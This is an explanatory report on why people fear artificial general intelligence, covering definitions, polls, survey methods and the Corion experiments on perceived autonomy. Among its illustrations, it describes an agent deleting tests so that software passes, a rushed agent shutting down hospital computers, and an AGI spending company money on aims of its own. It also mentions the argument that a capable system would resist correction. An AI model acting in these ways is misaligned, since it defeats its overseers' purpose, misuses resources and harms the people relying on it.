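# Why people fear artificial general intelligence: machines acting for themselves, loss of control, and racing

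## What AGI means and how public fears about it are measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Those who fear it tend to give one or more of three reasons: it would act for itself, humans would lose control of it, and companies and countries are racing to build it. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, also write about autonomy, control and racing, but they often mean something more specific by these words. A person who says "I am afraid of AI" may be thinking of a scammer with a cloned voice, a lost job or the end of the human species, so the terms need to be used carefully.

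### AGI and the terms around it

AGI has no single agreed definition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Cognitive tasks include writing, programming and analysing data, but not physical work. An AGI could, for example, prepare a company's tax return and plan a chemistry experiment, each as well as a professional.

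Other definitions set different standards. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and assesses AI systems with the kinds of tests psychologists use to measure human cognitive abilities. Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost every economically relevant task better than the median person. The median person translates badly and cannot write software, so a machine could pass that test at many tasks long before it matched a professional. A respondent might reasonably expect high-level machine intelligence within ten years and AGI much later, so a poll about one is a poor guide to opinion about the other. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most of these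 definitions, arguing that human cognition is not itself general, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

None of these definitions requires an AGI to want anything or to act without a request. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, notes that the well-educated-adult standard leaves out autonomous agency and does not settle whether good performance on request is enough. A system that does nothing until someone types a question might therefore qualify as AGI. The popular fear is largely about what AGI would do unasked, and justifying that fear takes an argument beyond these definitions.

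A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but they can only play chess. A superintelligence would have the same lead over the best mathematicians, engineers and negotiators at once.

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with little or no human oversight. For example, a coding agent given a bug report searches the code for the cause, writes a fix, runs the program to test it, and tries again if the fix fails. Such agents already exist, and an agent can be limited to a narrow range of tasks.

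Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and those its makers or users intended. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to make software pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. The agent has satisfied the instruction but defeated its purpose, without anyone intending harm. Misuse is harm that people do with AI, and the system may work exactly as its user wishes. Bengio and colleagues document the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and nonconsensual sexual images.

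Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a disaster from which humanity could never recover. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be an example. The term refers to the severity of the outcome, whatever its cause. Misuse or misalignment could in principle lead to an existential disaster, although most cases of either are far smaller. Many surveys use phrases that also cover much less severe outcomes. Zhang and Dafoe, for example, asked respondents about "global risks", defined as events that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population.

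Members of the public rarely sort their worries under these headings, and survey questions often do not ask them to. Many questions are about "AI", and people differ in what they take that to be. Zhang and Dafoe showed respondents ten technologies, all of which used AI or machine learning, and asked which ones did. Of those who received the question with the term "artificial intelligence", 64% picked social robots and 63% picked virtual assistants, while most did not pick Google Search, Google Translate or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon. That was more than four years before ChatGPT, and the familiar examples have surely changed. But the result suggests that people associated the term with machines that talk or move more than with the software they used every day, and answers to questions about "AI" may reflect that association.

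### What AI agents can do in late 2026

Some of this fear concerns systems that do not yet exist, but agents can already do hours of skilled work alone, and AI companies use them to build the next generation of AI. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on work inside the company, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run (the long computation that produces a model) but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. OpenAI also warned that part of the gain may have come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que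 sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026).

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that an agent is expected to complete at a given rate, such as half the time. On METR's original chart, that length doubled about every four months. After METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, progress looked less even. It was still fast where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. However, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

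Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show agents far behind the benchmark trends, with the gap widening. This is a serious objection to forecasts that agents will soon carry out year-long projects alone. It is a weaker reason to treat the whole matter as distant, since OpenAI's own figures on real work also doubled in seven months for the shorter tasks.

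Some evidence suggests that AI is speeding up the development of AI. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR found that the models of Anthropic, another leading developer, were improving on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, and estimated that using AI in research might explain about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

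### How researchers study public fear

Most of what we know about public fear of AGI comes from surveys, and most of those surveys are American. Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans a question from a European poll, and 82% agreed that AI and robots require careful management, compared with 88% of people in the European Union. The statement is so mild that these similar results are weak evidence that the two populations have similar fears of AGI.

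The most common tool is the closed question, which offers fixed answers. It measures how many people agree with a statement when shown it. It is also the best tool for tracking change, because the wording stays the same. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) asked separate American samples the same questions in 2021 and 2023, so they could compare the results directly. They printed short definitions of terms such as "sentience" on every page where the terms appeared, but acknowledged that people might still understand them differently.

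A closed question cannot show whether respondents had ever thought about the matter before, and its format can shape their answers. When Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans how likely each of fifteen global risks was to occur within ten years, the average answers implied that about eight would happen. One explanation they offer is that people tended to choose the middle option on the scale, a 40–60% chance. If so, the percentages may not reflect what respondents actually expected.

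Questions about importance can mislead in a similar way. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents rated AI failures that would kill at least a tenth of humanity as less important than machines that might act against their users' values, for instance by physically hurting someone. Zhang and Dafoe suppose that respondents gave the disaster a lower rating because they thought it improbable. If so, a low rating on such a question may reflect disbelief in the danger rather than indifference to it.

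A forced-choice question makes people pick between two fears, such as AI taking jobs and AI escaping human control. It shows which fear they put first, which separate questions may not reveal if respondents call everything "very important". But it can also suggest a conflict that people do not feel. In a different part of their survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked separately whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. The answers had a correlation of only −0.05, so people who supported one policy were hardly more likely to oppose the other. If the survey had made people choose, the country would have looked divided into two camps. A forced choice also hides how strong the fears are, because someone terrified of both dangers and someone barely bothered by either can give the same answer.

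Open-ended questions ask people to reply in their own words. Researchers then sort the replies into themes and count how often each theme occurs. This method captures what comes to mind without prompting, and it can turn up reasons that no survey designer thought to list. Its percentages run much lower than those from closed questions, and the two are not directly comparable. If one reply in ten mentions loss of control, the other nine people may also think it could happen but have written about something else, such as jobs. Sorting the replies also takes judgement. A reply such as "it will turn on us" could go under autonomy, loss of control or hostile intent, depending on the researchers' rules.

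The reasons people give for fearing AI may be afterthoughts, because people do not fully know what causes their own attitudes. Someone may first feel uneasy about AI, perhaps because their friends do, and find a respectable reason only when an interviewer asks for one. In such cases, open-ended answers are better evidence of which reasons people find presentable than of what caused their unease.

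Vignette experiments are better at identifying causes. Researchers randomly divide people into groups, give each group a different version of a short description, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, any difference in answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the texts. Zhang and Dafoe ran such an experiment with messages about military AI. A message about the risks of an arms race slightly lowered support for more investment, while a nationalist message and an appeal to common humanity had no measurable effect.

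Even in an experiment like this, the cause can be hard to identify. The message about risk quoted Elon Musk and the appeal to common humanity quoted Stephen Hawking, so a difference in responses could come from the speaker or the argument. The experiment also shows only what can change an answer within a few minutes, while the fears people bring to a survey may have formed over years and in other ways.

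Some researchers analyze online comments instead of interviewing people. They collect what people have written under videos, news stories or posts about AI and sort it much as they would sort survey replies. Because no researcher questioned the commenters, the comments show which arguments people use on one another and in what language. However, commenters select themselves, a few prolific writers can supply a large share of the text, and the video or story has already set the subject. Researchers can therefore establish that an argument is in circulation, but they can't estimate from the comments how many people in the population accept it.

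### The cause of a fear and the case for it

Researchers can use these methods to learn what people fear and, at best, what led them to fear it, but no survey can show whether the fear is justified. Suppose a woman has been afraid of intelligent machines since she saw *The Terminator* at twelve. The film caused her fear, but it isn't evidence about how AI systems behave. There might still be a sound argument that AGI would be hard to control, in which case she is right for a bad reason. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for dismissing a claim merely because of where it came from.

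The reverse inference also fails. Even if the safety researchers' argument is sound, it may not be why people are afraid. Someone who can recite it perfectly may have been afraid for years before hearing it.

How much weight the number of people who fear AGI should carry depends on why they fear it. If most took their fear from fiction, they would probably hold it whether or not AGI was dangerous, so its popularity would add almost nothing to the case. If many became afraid after seeing AI agents ignore instructions at work, their agreement would count as some evidence, though less than a direct study of the agents. Judging the argument itself requires checking whether its premises are true, such as the claim that a capable system would have reason to resist correction, and whether the conclusion follows from them.

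## The reasons people give for fearing AI

About three-quarters of Americans say they are concerned when pollsters ask whether AI might threaten human survival. But when pollsters ask people to explain in their own words why they consider AI risky, only about one adult in ten gives human control of AI as the main reason. Most people take the danger seriously when someone mentions it, but other worries, such as lost jobs, false information and the decline of human abilities, tend to come to mind first. Few people bring up a race between companies or countries without prompting.

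### Questions that name the danger

The three-quarters figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults released on 30 September. In it, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. A person can be concerned about what AI "could potentially" do while thinking disaster unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred could reasonably be somewhat concerned, since everyone's life would be at stake. The 73% therefore probably includes many people who expect AI to turn out fine.

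Politico asked instead how large the risk is. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. *Poll* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze, reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate risk, for a total of 63%. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports the same poll, but its title overstates the result, because a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified, and only 37% saw a greater one.

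In October, ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked Americans to rate the risk of several possible consequences of AI's growth. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions without it (62%) and increasing economic inequality (54%).

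Much of the gap between the results of 73%, 63% and 33% comes from which answers each pollster counted. If we count only the strongest answers, 38% were very concerned, 37% thought the destruction of humanity a significant risk or almost certain, and 33% saw a high risk of extinction. The close match may be partly luck, because being concerned about a danger is different from thinking it probable. Still, roughly a third of American adults seem to take the danger very seriously, and another quarter to a third seem to take it somewhat seriously.

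Public First began its fieldwork just as current and former Anthropic employees were making headlines with warnings that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by calling for a slowdown. Some of the concern in these polls might fade as the headlines do, but one result from the Quinnipiac University Poll suggests that attitudes are steadier. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the reverse, little changed from March. However, views on extinction could easily change without affecting answers to a question about daily life.

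Democrats report more worry than Republicans, though the gap depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 17% of voters on both the left and the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding those who saw a significant or moderate risk brings the totals to 72% on the left and 61% on the right. The gap is wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats thought the risks of AI were "very serious", compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans.

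### People using AI, or AI acting alone

The fear of AGI is largely about what a machine would do on its own, but more Americans are afraid of what people will do with AI. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion. The third who chose autonomous AI is still a large share for a danger that few people have experienced.

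The two options overlap. Suppose a company releases an agent without testing it properly because a rival is about to launch one, and the agent shuts down a hospital's computers. A respondent could reasonably blame either the agent, which acted autonomously, or the people who released it. Someone who mainly fears racing has no obvious answer. The ABC poll's item about hacking has a similar problem, because AI could break into a computer system on a criminal's orders or without anyone's.

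Anthropic (2026) found the same preference in a much larger survey, which YouGov ran for the company in November and December 2025. The 51,993 respondents, all Americans aged 16 or over, marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss came first at 64%, followed by "cognitive dependency" (people becoming unable to think for themselves) at 56% and misinformation at 52%. More people worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue".

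Only three of the 20 harms worried a majority of respondents, and every harm worried at least a quarter, so the share worried about a rogue AI was between 25% and 50%. These results call for some caution because Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in how the public sees its dangers. But Quinnipiac does not sell AI, and its respondents also put misuse ahead of autonomous AI.

Job loss leads many of these lists, but many people seem to fear mass unemployment without expecting to lose their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete. That was seven points more than a year earlier, but less than half the share of people who told Anthropic they worried about AI and jobs. The comparison is rough because workers are only part of the public and "technology"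 is broader than AI.

One possible reason misuse worries people more than a machine acting alone is that misuse is more familiar. Anthropic points out that the most common fears in its survey all had a precedent in earlier technology: machines had already replaced workers, smartphones had made people dependent, and social media had spread false stories. Almost everyone has also heard of fraud and spying. A machine that adopts its own aims has no precedent outside fiction, so people may find it harder to picture or think it less likely.

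Distrust of the people in charge may also matter. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% of respondents had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", and 3% had a lot. In Anthropic's survey, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, the lowest figure for any institution listed, compared with 20% for the federal government. People who distrust these companies have reason to fear misuse. They also have reason to fear AGI, since they are unlikely to believe a company that says its systems are under control. Respondents were not asked whether they made either connection.

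Whatever their main fear, most Americans want AI companies to be more careful. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options on the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. The Blaze reports that in the Politico poll, 48% favored a pause, 31% opposed one and 22% did not know. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports a preference for slowing AI development over stopping it.

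However, most people would choose other remedies before a slowdown. Anthropic asked its respondents to pick the three measures that would do most to ensure that AI benefits humanity. Only 27% included slowing development for safety, while 47% included holding companies legally liable for harm. These answers date from late 2025, so opinion may have hardened since. But supporting a slowdown when asked about one is consistent with thinking that lawsuits would do more good.

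### Reasons in people's own words

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans to rate the risks of AI for society, and 57% rated them high or very high. Pew then asked those people to explain their main reason in their own words. Pew's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) reports that 27% of them wrote about the erosion of human abilities and connections, for example people becoming lazy or less able to think critically. Another 18% wrote about the difficulty of telling what is true, 17% about people's ability to control AI, and 11% about crime and other malicious uses. Job loss is not among the four reasons Pew describes.

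These percentages apply only to the 57% who rated the risks high. About 10% of all adults rated the risks high and gave control as their main reason (0.57 × 0.17). The same calculation gives about 15% of adults for eroded abilities, 10% for false information and 6% for nefarious uses. Pew did not ask the 26% who rated the risks medium for their reasons, and some of them may worry about control too.

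The 10% also includes people who were not thinking of machines escaping control. To illustrate the control theme, Pew quotes a man in his sixties who expected AI to develop too fast for society to regulate it or anticipate its effects. His concern is about laws and institutions, and it would apply equally to a technology that only did what it was told. In its published themes, Pew does not separate answers like his from fears that AI will resist its makers, so the share of adults whose main reason was machines escaping control was probably below 10%.

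Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, sorted people's fears into narrower categories. They recruited 330 Americans online, chosen to reflect the population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning, and asked them to write down their fears and hopes about AI. They compared the fears with those in *Time* magazine's interviews with 100 "AI influencers", the executives, researchers, artists and policymakers on its 2023 list of the most influential people in AI. The table shows how often some of the fears came up. A dash means that a fear was not among the influencers' main themes.

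| Fear | Mentions by the public | Mentions by influencers |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 144 | 13 |
| Irresponsible use, for example by countries or businesses | 66 | 11 |
| Spread of misinformation | 55 | – |
| AI becoming uncontrollable | 49 | – |
| AI gaining consciousness | 19 | – |
| Loss of privacy | 17 | 12 |
| More global conflict | 17 | 8 |

Members of the public mentioned fears 493 times. About 10% of these mentions were of uncontrollable AI and 4% of conscious AI, compared with 29% for jobs. One person could mention several fears, so these counts cannot be turned into percentages of people. Moreira and colleagues write in their abstract that the public fears AI getting out of control. Some participants did, but job loss came up almost three times as often.

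Fear of an AI race is harder to find in these answers. The "irresponsible use" theme covers crime, surveillance, exploitation by companies and governments, and AI's energy consumption, so it is a poor measure of concern about racing. The nearest match is global conflict, which made up only 3% of the public's mentions. It was far more prominent among the influencers, who talked about shifts in global power, arms races and a widening divide between democratic and authoritarian countries. For every ten mentions of jobs, the influencers mentioned global conflict about six times and the public about once.

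This suggests that insiders fear racing more than the public does. People who build AI or advise governments on it have to think about rivals, and most other people don't. But the difference may also come from how the fears were collected. Members of the public wrote a few lines in a survey, while the influencers gave long interviews about their work, and journalists are likely to ask political advisers about politics.

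Almost all of this evidence is American. A rare exception is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which covers 159 countries. In December 2025, 80,508 users of Claude, the company's AI model, discussed their hopes and worries with a version of Claude that Anthropic set up to interview them. Claude then sorted the responses, and one interview could count toward several worries. The most common worry was unreliable answers from AI (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and "autonomy and agency" (21.9%).

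Anthropic's autonomy category is about people losing their autonomy, whereas the usual fear of AGI is about machines acting for themselves. The category covers AI making decisions without oversight, but also people becoming passive and employers or others forcing AI on them. A man who feels that he can no longer write a letter without help belongs in this group, even if he has never worried about a machine with its own aims. The interviews included only people who had chosen to use one company's product, so they provide little evidence about people who avoid AI.

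Online, losing "control" can likewise mean losing control of AI or of one's own chatbot habits. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, studied posts from 2023 to 2025 on two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. They used language models to give each post one main theme. Only 12.3% of the posts were mainly about AI systems with the wrong goals, AI agents or threats to human existence, while 38.6% were about self-regulation, in which people described compulsive chatbot use, relapses and attempts to quit.

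The less common subject drew more fear. Zhu and colleagues had another model score the emotions in each post, and fear was highest in posts about autonomy and control and in those about technical risks. Posts about self-regulation showed the most sadness and disgust. One user described being "genuinely terrified" after listening to experts discuss the risks of AI. This pattern deserves more weight than the percentages, because the researchers' choice of two forums largely determined the mix of subjects. The researchers also describe a collection of 2,428 posts, but the counts for their themes add up to only 1,185.

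### How 73% and 10% fit together

Quinnipiac's 73% and the 10% derived from Pew come from different questions. Quinnipiac asked people whether a particular danger concerned them, while Pew asked for one main reason, so Pew did not record the other fears of someone who named laziness or fake videos.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, for example, was interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He named job loss as his main concern and described self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. He also brought up *The Terminator* and its killer robots, and said that people relate to it. A pollster asking for his main reason would record jobs, though he could easily also express concern if asked whether AI might threaten humanity.

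The study by Moreira and colleagues produced both kinds of result from the same 330 people. Participants first wrote down their own fears, which were mostly about things other than human survival and oversight. They then looked at the influencers' views and compared pairs of goals drawn from them, choosing the one they would wish, looking back from ten years in the future, that society had spent money on. But in these comparisons, keeping AI under human oversight came 3rd out of 40 goals and "Prevent AI from destroying humanity" came 6th. Reading the influencers' views may have helped change people's priorities, as everyone in the analysis had read at least five.

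Racing ranked much lower in the same exercise, with avoiding AI-driven competition between democratic and authoritarian countries in 39th place. Some participants may have thought this competition harmless or even useful, and others may have doubted that money could stop it. Avoiding a slowdown of AI caused by strict regulation came last, so the low rank for competition probably doesn't reflect a wish to go faster.

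A change in opinion could also explain part of the gap between 73% and 10%. Quinnipiac ran its survey fifteen months after Pew's, and by then AI company leaders were publicly calling for a slowdown. If Pew asked its question again, more people might well mention control. But only an enormous change would bring the figure near 73%, because people can give just one main reason and there are many to choose from.

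The 73% figure is the better guide to how people will receive a warning about AGI. Only 11% of Quinnipiac's respondents were not concerned at all, so few listeners will dismiss the subject outright when a politician raises it. The 10% figure better reflects what people think about unprompted, so a campaign would be wrong to assume that most voters already spend time worrying about runaway machines.

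Every year, Chapman University in California surveys Americans about a wide range of fears, including ones that have nothing to do with technology. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), AI reached the top ten for the first time this year, with harm to the political process third and harm to the economy seventh. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the survey, explains that the researchers had never before included questions specifically about AI, which makes the ranking weaker evidence of growing fear than it sounds.

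Of the 1,221 adults surveyed in April 2026, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid of AI harming politics, and 61.1% feared corrupt government officials, more than anything else on the list. Both fears are about how a country is run, and AI could harm politics without having goals of its own.

Most of this fear doesn't seem to come from experience with AI. Gazzetta reports that 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared its effect on politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI daily at work worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who did not use AI. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like it may use it more. In either case, the most worried group has the least direct knowledge of how these systems behave.

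None of these figures measures fear of AGI exactly. Quinnipiac asked about "future AI systems", which invites people to imagine something far more capable than a chatbot. Pew asked about AI in general, and many respondents described what they could already see, such as children skipping the hard part of learning or criminals copying a voice. If Pew had asked about AGI, respondents might have mentioned loss of control and jobs much more often.

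## Autonomy and the sense that a machine has a mind

The Americans who told Quinnipiac that autonomous AI concerned them more than misuse may have understood "autonomous" differently, because it can mean at least three things. An AI system has operational autonomy if it can carry out a task without step-by-step human direction. It has self-set goals if it has adopted aims no one assigned to it. It is sentient if it can feel things such as pleasure or pain. A machine can have operational autonomy without the other two, but experiments suggest that people who hear about one of these properties tend to assume others.

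### Three meanings of "autonomous"

A household thermostat has a little operational autonomy because it turns on the heating without anyone having to press a switch. But a person chose the temperature, and the thermostat cannot adopt a different aim. There is also no reason to think it feels the cold it detects.

A coding agent left running overnight has a lot of autonomy. Suppose a programmer asks it to make a slow program run twice as fast. By morning it has timed each part of the program, tried four changes, undone three of them and written a report on the fourth. The programmer chose none of these steps, so in a sense the agent set some goals for itself, such as finding out which part was slow. But it pursued them only as a means to the programmer's goal, and its ability to work unsupervised doesn't indicate that it feels anything.

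Some cases are harder to classify. The misaligned agent that deleted its tests was still working on its assigned task and had adopted no new aim, but a newspaper might well report that it had "acted on its own".

An AGI that ran a company's warehouses might one day stop sending out orders and start spending the company's money on telescopes to study distant galaxies. Such a system would have self-set goals as well as operational autonomy. A flaw in its training might have given it the new goal, and it could pursue that goal without experiencing anything, though many people would picture it as bored with warehouses or curious about the stars.

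Ordinary usage is closest to the warehouse case. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2026), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues first asked Americans what "autonomy" and "sentience" meant to them. For autonomy, people wrote about independence, freedom, decision-making and control. A separate group ranked capacities by how well they fitted the word, and free will, changing one's goals and making one's own choices, none of which a thermostat has, were among the highest. For sentience, people chose emotions, pleasure and pain, but also self-awareness, human-like intelligence and, again, free will. The two ideas therefore overlapped before participants had read about any particular machine.

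Researchers don't always distinguish these meanings of autonomy either. Pauketat and colleagues mostly treat autonomy as the power to choose one's own goals, but they also give the Roomba as an example of an autonomous machine. This robot vacuum cleaner finds its own way around furniture but doesn't choose whether to clean.

### The Corion experiments

To find out what people infer from each idea, Pauketat and colleagues invented Corion, a "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information. They ran four vignette experiments with a total of 2,702 American adults recruited online. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which makes it harder to present a lucky result as one they had predicted.

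In Experiment 1, 254 people read one of two lists of facts about Corion, each followed by an example. In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on at any time and acted independently of others. In the example, a cool breeze cooled the room, and Corion switched itself on, gave up its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead. In the other version, Corion could never turn itself on, and it stayed off until someone needed a calculation. The autonomous Corion resembles the AGI in the warehouse because it changes its goal, not because it switches on when the room cools, which a thermostat also does.

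Both groups then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. They rated, from 0 to 100, how much autonomy, sentience and mind Corion had. They also answered questions, on scales from 1 to 7, about whether AI in general might harm people, how people should treat it, and whether they supported bans on certain advanced forms of it.

Pauketat and colleagues report the differences between the groups as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. For example, readers of the autonomous version rated Corion's autonomy at 74.7 on average, and readers of the other version rated it at 11.6. The standard deviation was about 19.8, so *d* = (74.7 − 11.6) / 19.8, or about 3.2. By convention, psychologists call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

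The table gives the results of Experiments 1 and 2. In Experiment 2, 256 other people read that Corion either could or could not feel. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced them.

| What participants rated | Effect of calling Corion autonomous (*d*) | Effect of calling Corion sentient (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Corion's autonomy | 3.20 | 1.64 |
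| Corion's sentience | 1.30 | 2.91 |
| Corion's mind (thought and emotion) | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| Whether AI deserves good treatment | 0.44 | 0.24* |
| Whether fairness applies to AI | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Harm from AI | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | 0.12* | 0.30 |

Autonomy had a very large effect on how much mind readers saw in Corion. Assuming the answers followed a bell curve, a random reader of the autonomous version would see more mind in Corion than a random reader of the other version about 85% of the time. For perceived harm, the figure would be only about 58%, where 50% would mean no effect. The average harm rating rose by about half a point on the seven-point scale.

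The autonomous version was about independence, goals and motivation, yet it raised ratings of Corion's sentience by about 30 points out of 100. Part of this increase may reflect a reasonable reading of the text, since the sentience questions covered sensory perception as well as pain, and a machine that reacts to a breeze must detect it somehow. The boss and the overtime may also have encouraged readers to think of Corion as a person, though both groups read that part.

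Another reason not to apply the large numbers directly to everyday talk about AI is that the comparison group read about a machine that was emphatically not autonomous. The experiment therefore compared two extremes, and adding "autonomous" to an ordinary product description would probably change people's views less.

The autonomous version had no significant effect on support for bans, and the same was true in Experiments 3 and 4. That doesn't necessarily mean people are relaxed about autonomous machines. Two of the three questions about bans concerned AI-enhanced humans and the development of sentient AI, not an assistant that changes its own goals. Someone might want strict limits on agents like Corion and have no opinion on enhanced humans.

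The harm questions were also general. Participants said whether robots and AIs might harm people, including future generations, after reading about a single assistant that used its freedom to study the weather. It is somewhat surprising that this affected their view of AI at all. The effect might have been much larger if Corion had used its freedom to move money out of the company's account.

### Goals without feelings, and feelings without goals

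In Experiment 2, readers made the opposite inference, from feelings to autonomy. In the sentient version, the breeze gave Corion intense pleasure and left it content for a long time. Readers rated this Corion's autonomy about 37 points higher than that of the Corion without feelings, although enjoying a breeze does not require the power to choose goals.

In both experiments, readers had to guess about the property that the text left out. Experiments 3 and 4, with 741 and 1,451 participants, removed much of the guesswork by telling everyone about both properties. Each person read about a Corion that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither, so Pauketat and colleagues could measure the effect of each property while holding the other fixed.

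Perceived harm rose with autonomy in both experiments and did not change measurably with sentience in either. Readers in Experiment 2 may therefore have worried more about a Corion with feelings because they assumed it would also do as it liked, an explanation that Pauketat and colleagues favor. When the text said that Corion had feelings but could not choose its own goals, the feelings added no detectable worry.

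Readers were also willing to accept that an autonomous machine might feel nothing. In Experiment 1, where they had to guess whether the machine could feel, autonomy raised perceived sentience by a *d* of 1.30. In Experiments 3 and 4, where the text told them, the published statistics imply a *d* of only about 0.25. People thus seem to infer feelings from autonomy mostly to fill in missing information.

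The effect of autonomy on perceived harm was small. It was 0.28 in Experiment 1, and the published statistics imply about 0.24 in Experiment 3 and 0.11 in Experiment 4, which had the largest sample. Because larger samples give more precise estimates, the true effect of a description like this one is probably nearer the bottom of that range. The effect was positive and statistically significant in all three experiments that varied autonomy, so its direction is more certain than its size.

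Describing Corion as sentient raised support for bans in Experiment 2, lowered it in Experiment 3 and made no difference in Experiment 4. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news coverage after the release of ChatGPT may have changed how people reacted between Experiments 2 and 3, or that the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" confused participants who were used to thinking of the two together. They dropped the labels for Experiment 4, but the increase seen in Experiment 2 did not return.

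Finally, they combined 42 effects from the four experiments in a meta-analysis. The average *d* was 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy, so reading about feelings changed people's reactions more. But these averages are a poor guide to fear. They mix large effects on what people thought of Corion with small effects on what they thought of AI in general, and in the crossed experiments autonomy affected perceived harm more than sentience did.

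Seeing a mind in a machine also made people kinder toward it. Participants who read about an autonomous Corion agreed more strongly that AI deserves respect, and sentience had a similar effect in the larger experiments. People can find a machine both more threatening and more deserving of fair treatment, as they often do with other people.

People can find a machine with feelings unpleasant to think about without seeing it as dangerous. Psychologists call this reaction the "uncanny valley of mind", after the older idea that robots become disturbing when they look almost human. In *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities* (Grundke, Appel and Stein, 2024), 391 German speakers and 617 Americans read about either a simple tool robot or one that could think and feel. The thinking, feeling robot increased aversion more among people who already disliked robots and less among those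 who enjoyed complex technology. The study mainly measured eeriness, which is different from expecting harm.

### Shopping apps, banking chatbots and disobedient robots

Corion had goals of its own, but operational autonomy alone can also make people suspicious. *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) defines autonomy as the degree to which an AI system can operate without human instructions or interference, and examines whether it makes people more likely to believe conspiracy theories about AI. Some of these theories were about powerful people, such as the claim that governments and corporations use AI to monitor everyone. Others claimed that AI itself secretly gathers information to control humanity. Belief in the two kinds of theory was so strongly correlated (0.78) that the researchers combined them.

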